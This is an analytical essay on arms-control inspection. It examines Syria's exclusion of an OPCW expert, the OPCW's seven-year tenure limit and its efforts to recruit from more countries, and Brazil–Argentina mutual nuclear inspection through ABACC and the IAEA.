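A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one member requests because it suspects another of a violation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part X, Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out extra rules for these. The Director-General chooses a special group from the routine inspectors, considering skill, experience and a wide spread of countries. Governments can accept or reject its members under the usual procedure. When a request arrives, the Director-General decides how many inspectors to send and which ones.

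Paragraph 2 of Part X bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the team. If the United States accused Russia, no American or Russian could take part. Part II's designation rules contain no such bar for routine inspections. The drafters presumably thought that nobody would trust a finding of guilt by the accuser's citizens or of innocence by the accused state's. The bar does not extend to allies, so British and Belarusian inspectors could both take part.

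The accusing state can send only an observer, whereas the parties to the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow can send inspectors. The observer may be a national of the accusing state, and the inspected state can refuse to accept one.

The accused government learns the inspectors' names and the location of the site at least 12 hours before the team lands. By then it can no longer object to anyone, but it can reject inspectors years earlier, when they first appear on the list. Suppose Russia had accepted 40 inspectors, 20 of them assigned to challenge inspections. If three of the 20 were American and two were Russian, an American request to inspect Russia would exclude those five and leave 15, some of whom would be ill, on leave or working in another country. A government that rejected inspectors freely could therefore weaken a challenge inspection long before anyone requested one.

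Nobody knows how well these rules would work, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021 and none seems to have done so since.

### The lead expert on Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, shortly after a chemical attack near Damascus that France's ambassador to the UN said killed more than 1,000 people. It had to declare all its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The declaration had many gaps, which the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team had been trying to fill since 2014. The team's specialists held rounds of consultations with Syrian officials, visited sites, took samples and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons.

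Syria amended its declaration 17 times, and the American representative told the Security Council in July 2022 that it had done so only after OPCW experts pointed out discrepancies. Of the 24 issues the team had raised, 20 were still open, according to the United Nations. Britain's representative said these included the whereabouts of several hundred tons of chemical agents and thousands of munitions.

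The 24th round took place in February 2021. According to an OPCW report forwarded by Guterres (2022) in *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General*, the Secretariat tried from 30 April 2021 to arrange a 25th round in Damascus. Syria at first did not reply, then repeatedly refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, who had been to Syria more than 20 times according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2022). The French ambassador counted six refusals.

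Syria said it had good reasons for refusing the visa and accused some experts of bias, but it did not give details in its public statements of July 2022. Two events in early 2021 may have contributed to the refusal. In February the team gave Syria laboratory results showing unexpected chemicals in samples from a declared site. On 21 April the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights because it had not declared all its weapons and facilities. The OPCW had therefore already used one of its main penalties before the visa dispute began.

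The Secretariat refused to send the team without the expert and proposed a smaller meeting in Beirut. The expert did not need a Syrian visa to go to Lebanon, but Syria said it would attend only if the expert stayed away. Syria was therefore objecting to the individual and had used the visa as a means of exclusion.

### Sovereign right or broken obligation

Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Atieh (2022), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* that Syria wanted the OPCW to replace only one member of the team, with anyone else the Secretariat considered suitable. He said Syria had never refused visas to the others and was ready to hold the round in Damascus, The Hague or Beirut. He blamed the delay on the Secretariat's insistence that either the whole team go or nobody.

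Two weeks later his colleague in New York made a similar case, recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2022). Albania's representative had complained that Syria wanted to choose its inspectors. The Syrian representative replied that Syria claimed only the right to accept or reject the people it dealt with. He said the Secretariat had other equally qualified experts, and its attachment to this one made Syria more suspicious.

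Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the assessment team existed only to help Syria write its declaration, had no authority to investigate, and depended on Syria's voluntary cooperation. He also blamed the Secretariat for earlier delays, saying that the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, had put off a visit in the summer of 2021 because of the heat, and that the Secretariat had later declined to pay for Syrian experts to come to The Hague. China asked the Secretariat to respect Syria's concerns about the visa and be flexible.

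The complaints about heat and travel costs could explain a delay of some months, but hardly one that had lasted more than a year. Syria openly admitted refusing the expert, so the dispute was about whether it was entitled to do so.

An ordinary member of the Convention could have legally excluded the expert by objecting in writing, without giving a reason, and waiting 30 days. But neither Syria nor Russia relied on this right in July 2022, and both spoke of sovereignty instead. Russia could hardly have invoked the right to object without undermining its own argument, because that right applies to inspectors, and Russia claimed that the team was not there to inspect.

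Syria also had obligations that other members did not. In September 2013 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to accept the personnel the OPCW designated and give them immediate and unfettered access. The Secretariat relied on this resolution, on decisions by the OPCW's governing bodies, and on the Convention's general duty to cooperate. The Secretariat's argument seems the better one. The Council imposed the requirement because it did not trust Syria with the freedom other members had, and the requirement would have had little effect if Syria could still turn away any expert it considered biased.

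By refusing the visa, Syria excluded an expert whom the resolution gave it no right to reject. Other members could use visas in the same way to get around the limits on objections. A consulate can delay a visa at any time, and its government can blame the paperwork. To prevent this, the Convention requires states to issue two-year visas in advance of any particular trip. Syria seems instead to have decided on visas trip by trip, which gave it a new chance to exclude the expert before every round.

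### Letters, then smaller teams

On 20 May 2022 the Secretariat suggested that the two sides exchange letters for the time being. It did not expect much, since letters had produced little during an earlier deadlock between June 2016 and April 2019. Syria's foreign minister accepted on 31 May and agreed that letters could not replace meetings, but he still insisted that the expert be excluded.

The letters yielded almost nothing. Since October 2020, the OPCW had been asking for a full account of the nerve agents made at a plant that Syria had declared never produced any. It was still waiting in September 2023, according to the United Nations' *Efforts Remain Unsuccessful in Organizing Consultations with Syria*. Syria's ambassador said his government had answered all the Secretariat's requests the month before.

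By then the Secretariat had softened its position. It sent several members of the team to Syria from 17 to 22 January 2023 and from 12 to 19 April for what it called limited activities. It did not count these visits as the 25th round. At a meeting with Syrian officials in Beirut that June, it repeated that full rounds must include every expert it chose.

The limited visits were still useful. In *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, Guterres (2024) forwarded a later OPCW report about unexpected chemicals in samples from two declared sites. The team had collected the samples between 2020 and 2023 and gave Syria the second set of results in October 2023. It had held no full round since February 2021, so the later samples very probably came from one of the two reduced visits. The team had apparently found new evidence against Syria's account even without its lead expert.

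The rounds resumed sometime after early September 2023, at least 30 months after the previous one. The 27th round took place in Damascus in May 2024, when the team visited three declared sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people. The OPCW's report on that month does not mention the disputed expert. Syria may have issued the visa, or the Secretariat may have dropped its condition without announcing it. The expert may also have left, since the OPCW limits how long most of its professional staff can stay.

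Syria continued to admit other OPCW inspectors throughout the dispute. In September 2022, they visited a military research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and noticed a chemical that Syria later had to explain. But Syria refused all contact with the OPCW team that identified the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Because Syria rejected the team's purpose, changing its personnel would not have helped.

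### After the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The OPCW wrote to the new authorities the next day, and on 8 February 2025 Arias became the first Director-General to visit the country. His delegation included a member of the team that identifies perpetrators, which had been unable to enter Syria since its creation in 2018. The new foreign minister addressed the Executive Council in March. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2025), the assessment team had by then raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

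OPCW experts went to Syria in March and April 2025. The new authorities issued visas, provided escorts and gave the experts unfettered access to sites and people, according to the United Nations. On the April trip the experts visited seven places, only two of which the old government had declared. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), they brought back documents found there, and two Syrian specialists told them things the old government had concealed.

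By November the experts had visited 19 sites, 15 of them undeclared places that the OPCW suspected of involvement in the weapons programme. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) concludes that the old government had deliberately left important parts of the programme undeclared. In June Syria signed a new agreement on the immunities of OPCW staff, and in October the OPCW opened a continuously staffed office there. Inspectors who take turns living in a country are harder to exclude by refusing a visa for each trip, though a later government could still decline to renew their visas.

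In late 2025, the remaining obstacles were mainly security and money rather than who the inspectors were. The OPCW expected to visit about 100 sites. Five of the most important were in the north-west, where the government was not in full control and could not yet protect visiting teams. Air strikes by a neighbouring country had postponed a trip in July. Syria also lacked the money to do its share of the work.

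These discoveries show that the old government had a great deal to hide, which makes its complaint that one individual was biased harder to believe. They do not show what the excluded expert would have found in 2021 or 2022, because the old government would have gone on hiding things from any team, while the new one opened undeclared sites and let its specialists talk.

### Should Arias have sent someone else?

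Arias had good reasons to hold out. The open questions were about details of Syria's account that had already changed several times, and someone who had made more than 20 trips would remember what officials had said before. A substitute could read the files but would be slower to notice that an answer had changed. If Syria had succeeded in removing the lead expert, the successor would also have known that asking the same questions might lead to the same result. Syria might also have made further demands, as Iraq had with UNSCOM.

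Arias had much less power behind him than UNSCOM did, because nobody was threatening Syria with force over a visa. Russia and China took Syria's side in the Security Council, where both have a veto. Syria had no deadline to meet, so it could wait.

The delay did less harm to the OPCW's work than a similar one would have done to the IAEA's in Iran, where a plant can enrich more uranium every week that inspectors are away. The OPCW's assessment team was mostly trying to reconstruct past activity. Stalling also did not clear Syria, because the Secretariat kept reporting, correctly as it turned out, that the declaration was incomplete. But documents disappear over time, and witnesses die or move abroad. Syria might also still have been making weapons, and that risk grew more serious the longer the team was away.

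Syria had offered to accept anyone else the Secretariat considered fit, and Arias could have tested the offer by naming a substitute with a similar reputation for persistence. A second refusal would have shown that the offer was insincere. But if Syria had accepted the substitute, it would have shown other governments that it could remove a lead expert without giving a public reason.

The reduced visits of 2023 were a better compromise. The Secretariat left the expert's place empty, so Syria did not get an experienced inspector replaced with a newcomer. The rest of the team could collect samples, and the expert could presumably study the results in The Hague. Syria did keep the expert out of those visits, but the Secretariat could still say that the full consultations had not taken place and that Syria was to blame.

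Arias was probably right to refuse a substitute, but he waited too long to send the rest of the team. More than 20 months passed between the first attempt to arrange the 25th round and the first reduced visit. Syria said all along that it would admit them, and the Secretariat knew from the earlier deadlock that letters would achieve little. A smaller team could probably have gone by early 2022.

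## Tenure limits and geographical balance at the OPCW

The OPCW would probably have lost its lead expert on the Syrian declaration eventually even if Syria had issued every visa, because most of its professional staff must leave after seven years, however well they perform. In 2023 alone, 35 of its about 100 inspectors reached the end of their tenure. No government is known to have removed nearly that many by objecting to individuals. The OPCW's members chose this limit themselves, and it also gives more countries a turn at supplying staff.

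### Competence and geography in the Convention

Article VIII, paragraph 44 of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes securing "the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in hiring, as the OPCW (2025) notes in a decision on rehiring staff. The OPCW must also give "due regard" to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". The drafters took this language almost unchanged from Article 101 of the UN Charter.

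Suppose one country already has ten nationals on the staff, another has none, and each has a candidate for the same post. If the first country's candidate is clearly better, the OPCW should hire her. If the two are about equal, it can choose the candidate from the country with no staff. The paragraph sets no quotas and does not specify whether a wide geographical basis means many countries or a fair spread across regions.

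Only citizens of member states may serve as inspectors or in other professional and clerical posts. Because the OPCW has 193 members, this rule excludes few people. Israel, which has signed but not ratified the Convention, and South Sudan, which has not signed it, attended the members' 2025 conference as observers, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

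### The seven-year limit

The members adopted the tenure limit on 2 July 1999 as part of the staff regulations, and decided further on how to apply it at a special session in April 2003. They call the OPCW a "non-career organisation" and repeat the phrase in later decisions without explaining it, so the reasons have to be inferred.

One reason for the tenure limit is probably fairness between countries. If inspectors stayed for a 28-year career, one person would hold each post for all that time. Under the seven-year limit, four people can hold it, each from a different country. But the OPCW doesn't have to replace a German with someone of another nationality, so the openings won't necessarily go to countries with no staff.

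Governments may also have wanted inspectors with recent experience of industry or defence laboratories, and may have been wary of permanent staff who were hard to remove. Tenure limits could make inspectors more independent or less. An inspector who cannot stay has less reason to please her superiors, but she will need another job, quite possibly with her own government or a chemical company, and may not want to offend either.

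The loss of experience is easier to work out. If 100 inspectors each stay exactly seven years, with arrivals spread evenly over time, about 14 leave every year (100 ÷ 7). At any moment their experience ranges evenly from zero to seven years, so the average is 3.5 years. About 14 inspectors are in their first year, and only about 29 have served more than five. With 28-year careers, the average would be 14 years.

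Inspectors spend much of that time in The Hague. In 2024 the OPCW's inspections and special missions took up 3,530 inspector-days, according to its annual report (OPCW, 2025). Divided among 100 inspectors, that is about 35 days each, so an inspector with the average 3.5 years would have spent about 120 days in the field. This figure is rough because other staff may have done some of the special-mission work.

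In practice, departures come in waves. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors reached their limit in 2023, including 21 team leaders. The total of 35 is about two and a half times the steady rate. The expiry of an earlier exception to the limit in April 2016 may help explain the wave, because anyone the OPCW hired that year to fill the gaps would have reached seven years in 2023.

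### A temporary exception, renewed

The members have been making exceptions for most of the limit's history.

| Decision | What the Director-General may do | Longest extra service | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Keep staff needed to verify the destruction of weapons | Three years, ending by 29 April 2016 | None stated |
| 2014 | Rehire former inspectors after at least a year away | Three years | 20% of inspectors |
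| 2017, 2019, 2022 | Rehire former inspectors after a break of any length | Three years | 20% of inspectors |
| 2023 | Extend staff contracts, one year at a time | Three years | 10 posts |
| 2024 | Rehire former inspectors after a break of any length | Three years | 20% of authorised inspector posts |
| March 2025 | Rehire former staff, normally after three years away | Seven years | 20 posts |

The 2011 decision extended a power that dated from 2003 and that the members had amended in 2006. By 2011 it was clear that some countries would not finish destroying their chemical weapons by the deadline of 29 April 2012, and the OPCW needed people who knew how to monitor the destruction. The OPCW (2011) described the extension as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future".

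The members made another exception three years later. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) let the Director-General bring back former inspectors, but only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. Each could return for no more than three years.

In October 2017 the Executive Council recommended renewing the power to rehire inspectors. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017) records the Council's view that rehiring had become a "critical requirement" for continuity, and that similar organisations could keep some staff for longer. The Council also dropped the rule that inspectors had to wait a full year before returning. The members accepted the renewal that November. They renewed the power again in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019), with more emphasis on having returning inspectors train their colleagues.

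By 2022 the pandemic had made the shortage worse. The Secretariat reported that too few inspections had taken place since 2020 for new inspectors to gain the experience they needed for promotion. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) therefore projected a deficit of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024, just as the 21 team leaders were due to leave. Time during the pandemic still counted towards the seven-year limit, so an inspector who joined at the start of 2020 spent about three of her seven years with little to inspect. Permanent staff could have made up the lost practice later.

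The renewal of November 2024 changed the cap on returning inspectors from 20% of inspectors employed to 20% of authorised posts, which helps most when the OPCW is short of staff. If the OPCW had 100 posts but had filled only 85, the old rule would have allowed 17 returning inspectors and the new one would allow 20.

The other two exceptions cover staff in general. In November 2023 the members let the Director-General extend contracts beyond seven years in exceptional cases where a project needed continuity. In that decision, the OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the tenure policy might keep the Secretariat from doing its job as well as possible. This power would have suited someone like the lead expert on Syria if it had existed in time.

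The decision of March 2025 goes furthest in allowing former staff to return. It followed a paper that New Zealand and Mexico submitted to the members in November 2024. The Director-General chooses a limited number of posts for which former staff may apply, and may waive the three-year break when urgent needs require more candidates. Former staff compete with all other applicants, whereas the older rule allows a former inspector to return only if no qualified newcomer is available. They can return only once, for a full seven years. A person could therefore serve a total of 14 years, and apparently 17 if the OPCW had extended their first contract by three years.

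### What the exceptions buy

The older rule on inspectors can raise the inspectorate's experience considerably if the OPCW uses it fully. If 20 of the 100 inspectors were serving three-year return terms after an earlier seven years, their experience would average 8.5 years, and the average for the whole inspectorate would rise from 3.5 to 4.5. The number with more than five years would rise from about 29 to about 43. The OPCW would then have more experienced inspectors to choose from as team leaders, and more to use as replacements if a government objects to one of them.

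But newcomers cannot fill those 20 posts, so they get about 11 vacancies a year from the other 80 instead of 14. Raising average experience by a year therefore means about three fewer openings a year for newcomers, some of whom would have come from countries with nobody on the staff. Returning inspectors also tend to reproduce the mix of nationalities the OPCW had when it first hired them.

The OPCW has other ways to limit the loss of expertise. In 2024 it held sessions for departing inspectors and the fifth group of rehired inspectors to pass on what they knew, and it stores the results in a digital archive. Eleven new inspectors joined that September and took a 12-week course. A month later, staff took part in a joint field exercise with the United States to practise verification work that the OPCW had not done for more than ten years. Training can teach a procedure, but it probably helps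 less with judging whether a plant manager's answer makes sense.

The Secretariat has reported a shortage of experience but not a drop in the quality of inspections. There is no public record of an inspection that failed because the inspectors were too new. Such a failure might not be recorded, however, because an inexperienced team that overlooked something would not know that it had.

### The Action Plan on Geographical Representation

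On 30 November 2023, the members allowed contract extensions and adopted a plan to recruit from more countries. The two decisions have consecutive numbers and may have been a bargain that gave the Secretariat more flexibility in return for more attention to geography.

A working group under Chile's ambassador, Jaime Moscoso Valenzuela, had drafted the plan in five meetings that autumn. Canada spoke for the Western group and Iran for the Asian one. Moscoso was careful to stay within paragraph 44 and to avoid adding much to the Secretariat's workload, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023).

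The OPCW's *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023) is cautious. It provides for more outreach in regions that supply few staff, funding for junior officers and fellows from those regions, and a 20% rise in the intern stipend. Its most precise measure lets the OPCW extend a job's application deadline and alert member governments if any one region accounts for fewer than 15% of the candidates when the deadline arrives.

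The 15% threshold for each region's share of applicants is fairly demanding, since equal shares among the OPCW's five regional groups would be 20% each. But it does not apply to the people the OPCW hires, and it counts regions rather than countries. If 100 people apply and 20 are from Asia, all of them Indian, Asia meets the threshold even though no other Asian country has a candidate.

The panels that recommend candidates include people from different regional groups, and the appointing official receives information about geographical representation. These practices could decide the choice between closely matched candidates, but they do not oblige anyone to appoint a weaker one.

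In March 2024 the Executive Council approved a programme to carry out the plan, according to the OPCW's *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2024). That year the OPCW's recruiters took part in seven events in regions with fewer nationals on the staff.

It is hard to tell whether these measures have worked, because there seems to be no current public breakdown of inspectors by region or nationality, or count of member states with no nationals on the staff. The Secretariat reports to the members every year on the composition of its staff, but the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) notes the latest of these reports without giving figures. The record of the November 2025 conference does the same for the annual report on the Action Plan.

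With 100 inspectors, at least 93 of the OPCW's 193 member states must have none, and the number is higher if any country has more than one. All 193 could in principle have someone on the OPCW's staff of about 500, which includes many people who do not carry out inspections.

### What governments want

Only India and Bangladesh made statements under the Action Plan agenda item at the November 2025 conference, though other members mentioned the plan elsewhere. In *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, India called equitable representation essential to the OPCW's "universal and inclusive character". It asked for targeted outreach but not quotas, and offered to help train people from other countries, which would enlarge the pool of candidates.

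China treats the issue as part of a wider case for developing countries. In a statement to the same conference, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China asked members to carry out the decision on the plan and called for more money for international cooperation and a more balanced membership of the OPCW's governing bodies. A more balanced Executive Council would change who judges complaints about rejected inspectors, but it would not change the makeup of the inspectorate.

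Western governments have not opposed the plan. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* applauds the work on geographical representation and welcomes the return to 241 industry inspections in 2027. Governments seem to differ mostly in emphasis. Mexico joined New Zealand in proposing longer service, so the push for it does not come only from the West.

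### Do balance and competence conflict?

The 2023 shortage is the best available test, and it points to the tenure limit rather than geography. The Secretariat blamed the departure of staff who had reached the seven-year limit and the lack of inspections during the pandemic. The members' decisions cite no case in which the OPCW had to take a weaker inspector for geographical balance. An organisation could recruit from every region and still let its inspectors stay for 20 years, but a country under-represented at the start would then wait much longer for its first vacancy.

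It is also easier to recruit widely for inspections of industrial plants, which took 63% of inspector-days in 2024, because many countries have chemical engineers who can do them. The skills are less widespread for the other 37%, which went on old or abandoned weapons, destruction plants and special missions, including those in Syria. Only eight countries have ever declared chemical weapons or related items to the OPCW under the main destruction rules. At the end of 2024, just 25 members had a laboratory that the OPCW had approved to analyse environmental samples, and 14 had one approved for samples from people's bodies.

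These figures are an imperfect guide, because a country can have good weapons chemists without an approved laboratory. But they suggest that a rule requiring equal regional shares among weapons specialists could lower standards, at least for some years. The current plan has no such rule. The OPCW can also train people, and the decisions on rehiring direct it to train potential inspectors from countries with little or no chemical industry.

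A proper test would compare inspectors from newly represented countries with other inspectors, for example by how many become team leaders within five years. The Secretariat must tell members each year how longer service affects its work and its geographical spread. Until such figures are public, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that the tenure limit clearly deprives the OPCW of experience, while the Action Plan probably does little harm.

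Events in Syria have since increased the demand for weapons specialists. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule, according to Newsday. In July the Executive Council approved plans to destroy weapons there. It also restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021, as Al-Monitor's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026) reported.

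The United States had destroyed the last declared national stockpile of chemical weapons by July 2023. Inspectors who joined after that have never watched a country destroy its declared stockpile. They can still learn from the destruction of the chemical shells that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, of which about 35,000 remained at the end of 2024. But the OPCW may well want some of its former team leaders back for Syria, and it has the power to rehire them.

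Industry inspections will need more people too. The OPCW carried out 200 in 2024, at about 11 inspector-days each, so a return to 241 would add roughly 450 days of work a year. In March, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) repeated its support for returning to 241. The extra visits would strain the supply of team leaders at first, but would give junior inspectors the practice they missed during the pandemic.

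OPCW members were due to review the rehiring of inspectors at their 2026 conference. The power to extend contracts comes up for review after three years, around the same time. Neither review's outcome seems to be public yet. The Executive Council will review the March 2025 decision in 2027.

Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss ambassador, became Director-General on 25 July 2026 and now decides how to use these powers. The members can renew her four-year term once, so she could serve a year longer than an ordinary inspector. Unless the OPCW staggers departures, the replacements for the 35 inspectors of 2023 will start to reach their limit in about 2030, when her first term ends.

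## Brazil and Argentina inspecting each other's nuclear sites

On 18 July 1991, Brazil and Argentina signed the treaty that created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). They are its only members, and ABACC splits almost everything evenly between them, whereas the OPCW has to share its posts among 193 countries. Brazilians inspect nuclear sites in Argentina, and Argentines inspect those in Brazil. As in party-on-party inspection, the inspectors are the two countries' own nationals, but a joint secretariat decides who goes on each visit.

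### From rivalry to inspection

Argentina and Brazil had both wanted independent nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and each doubted that the other's programme was peaceful (Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge). By the late 1980s both could enrich uranium, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while the military still ruled both countries. In a talk in the mid-1990s, Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who worked on the inspection system and then for ABACC, said that the two countries at first carried out only the parts on safety and radiation protection. The talk appears in *Afternoon Session*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

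Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents issued five joint declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1988, according to a later declaration held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Two of the five accompanied visits to enrichment plants, which no treaty yet required. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation went to Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu. The next year Argentine scientists and enrichment experts visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó, about 100 kilometres from São Paulo.

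In July 1990 the governments asked their specialists to design a common set of rules for nuclear material. The specialists expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country directly. Marzo said the specialists had heard nothing about a new agency or international inspectors. In January 1991 the two sides exchanged lists of their facilities and material and began trial inspections, six months before they signed the treaty that created ABACC.

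### Who inspects whom

A four-member Commission, two from each country, runs ABACC. In the mid-1990s each country sent the head of its nuclear authority and a foreign ministry official. A Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro works under the Commission. Its senior Brazilian and senior Argentine alternate each year as Secretary and deputy. Each of its technical areas also had one officer from each country.

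Each government suggests inspectors, the Commission approves a list, and the Secretariat picks people from it for each inspection, paying them for the days they work rather than employing them permanently. Marzo put the total at 70, about 35 from each country. Some worked in enrichment plants, power reactors or fuel factories. ABACC tried to send inspectors in pairs, with a safeguards specialist who concentrated on the accounts and measurements and a second inspector who knew how that type of plant worked and could spot undeclared changes to its design.

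ISIS reproduces Marzo's figures for the early years:

| Year | Inspections | Inspector-days in facilities | All days worked for ABACC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 11 | 28 | 114 |
| 1993 | 35 | 106 | 373 |
| 1994 | 186 | 562 | 1,506 |
| 1995 | 144 | 683 | 1,489 |

In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards, and it carried out 119 inspections. If Brazil and Argentina still supply equal numbers of inspectors, each supplies 49.

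These inspectors get much less practice than full-time ones. In 1995, 70 people shared 683 days inside facilities, or about ten days each, compared with roughly 35 field days for an OPCW inspector in 2024. But an engineer who runs a fuel plant all year already knows what one looks like. That may be why ABACC's general course for ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 lasted five days, while the IAEA's introductory course takes six months.

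The two countries' inspectors have different workloads, even though their numbers are equal. An undated page on the ABACC website lists 51 installations in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, so Brazil's inspectors have about twice as many places to cover. But Brazil has three of the five enrichment plants, so Argentina needs more inspectors who understand enrichment and would probably find it harder to replace one.

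### How a government could refuse an inspector

A host government can influence the choice of ABACC inspectors when the Commission approves the list. Two of the four members come from the host country, so they can presumably block a name whether the Commission decides by majority or by consensus. Marzo described no later step at which the host could reject someone already on the list. Argentines and Brazilians can generally visit each other's countries without a visa, so a host can't keep an inspector out by refusing one, as Syria did with the OPCW's expert.

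Nor could either country exclude a nationality and keep the system going. If Brazil refused all Argentines, ABACC would have nobody to send there.

No public account seems to record either government rejecting an ABACC inspector. This is weak evidence that neither has done so, because a rejection could leave few traces. A commissioner could tell a colleague privately that an engineer would be unwelcome, and the other government could leave that engineer off its next list. Still, an open quarrel over inspectors would probably have become known in more than 30 years.

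### A second set of inspectors

The IAEA's inspectors come under different rules, set out in an agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed on 13 December 1991. The agreement took effect on 4 March 1994 and copies the model safeguards agreement's rules on designation and refusal almost word for word (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991).

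The main difference is that the two states reply to the IAEA "through ABACC", so each can expect to find out if the other is rejecting IAEA inspectors. A government acting alone could keep its rejections between itself and the agency. The text also refers throughout to acceptance by "the States Parties", in the plural. Read literally, this requires both states to accept an inspector, so an objection by Brazil could keep her out of Argentina too. The two governments may well handle this more flexibly in practice.

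Neither country seems to have adopted the Additional Protocol, so silence still does not count as acceptance of a proposed inspector. A Brazilian defence policy document hosted by the Cyber Policy Portal notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has treated the four-party agreement as politically equivalent to the Protocol since June 2011. The two differ on designation, though treating them as equivalent may be reasonable for export controls.

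### Why two neighbours were not enough

The presidents' declaration of November 1990 began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The declaration committed both countries to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, fully into force. That treaty requires IAEA safeguards, so ABACC inspections alone would not have satisfied it.

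Foreign governments also had reason to want their own assurance. Both countries had developed enrichment outside international inspection, and outsiders had to take their word that they were now checking each other properly. The two countries were suspicious of each other but also had much in common. Both had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Oliveira (2014) describes a shared belief that they would be shut out of nuclear technology unless they developed it independently. They negotiated with the IAEA as a single delegation, which they had never done before with any international body, according to a 2016 joint statement reproduced by latin-america.jp. This was a sign of trust, but it could also worry anyone who suspected them of covering for each other.

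ABACC's staffing gives some grounds for that suspicion. Each government chooses whom to nominate, so it could leave out its most stubborn experts as a favour to its neighbour, whereas under most treaties the host has to object to such people openly. Some inspectors also work in the kind of plant they inspect. An Argentine enrichment engineer who reports a problem in Brazil might expect Brazilians to be equally strict when they inspect his own plant. That could encourage both sides to overlook small faults, even if neither wanted to hide anything serious.

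The best argument that inspectors would not cover up for the neighbouring country is that doing so would endanger their own. A Brazilian bomb would have threatened Argentina more than almost anyone else, and the same was true of an Argentine bomb and Brazil. ABACC gives a version of this reasoning when it says that it has each country's inspectors check the other's sites "to maintain the impartiality of the results". The argument is stronger for a hidden weapons programme than for sloppy bookkeeping, which threatens nobody much. It also depends on some rivalry continuing, and the two countries now call their relationship a strategic alliance.

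The four-party agreement does more to address the criticism because it requires the IAEA to make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection reports, and when both take samples, they do so together from the same randomly selected items. If an ABACC team softened a result, the IAEA's analysis of the same item could expose it. The IAEA also considers how independent plant operators are of ABACC's safeguards when it decides how much to inspect, a test adapted from the model agreement.

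The IAEA has not reported that either country diverted nuclear material. This is more persuasive than ABACC's own clean record, since a lenient inspectorate would also report no violations. But comparing samples works only at sites the two countries have declared, and without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA has less power to look for undeclared ones.

The IAEA was cautious from the beginning. South Africa had recently admitted, while the agency was checking its first declaration, that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. By March 1995 the IAEA had almost finished checking the material Argentina and Brazil had declared. When Marzo spoke, it was still visiting sites to see whether the two countries had left anything out, and it had set no deadline.

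### Working side by side

Using two inspectorates cost more than using one, and at first they cooperated badly. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory holding a few kilograms of material. Each organisation put its own seals on containers, and the IAEA brought its own measuring equipment from Vienna. Marzo blamed the IAEA's reluctance to coordinate on its long and difficult experience with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate.

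The agreement itself contributed to the problem by requiring ABACC and the IAEA both to avoid unnecessary duplication and to reach independent conclusions. Marzo acknowledged that these aims conflict. If the IAEA simply trusted ABACC's measurements, it would save money but lose the independence that made its presence reassuring.

The IAEA and ABACC now carry out their inspections in Argentina and Brazil jointly. In 2004 the IAEA adopted an accounting system that ABACC had developed for joint audits, and inspectors from both organisations have since taken a course together on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, according to ABACC. A committee of the four parties is supposed to meet at least once a year, but it has met less often than that since 1994, holding its 24th meeting in November 2026. Coordination has apparently not needed constant attention from officials at that level.

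Joint inspection makes individual refusals less damaging. If Argentina had no suitable centrifuge specialist available one month, the IAEA could still bring one, and if Brazil objected to the IAEA's specialist, an Argentine could still visit the plant. ABACC may also send inspectors with the IAEA's, as long as they do not delay the IAEA team. A government that wanted to keep all expertise out of a visit would have to interfere with both groups.

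### Covered centrifuges at Resende

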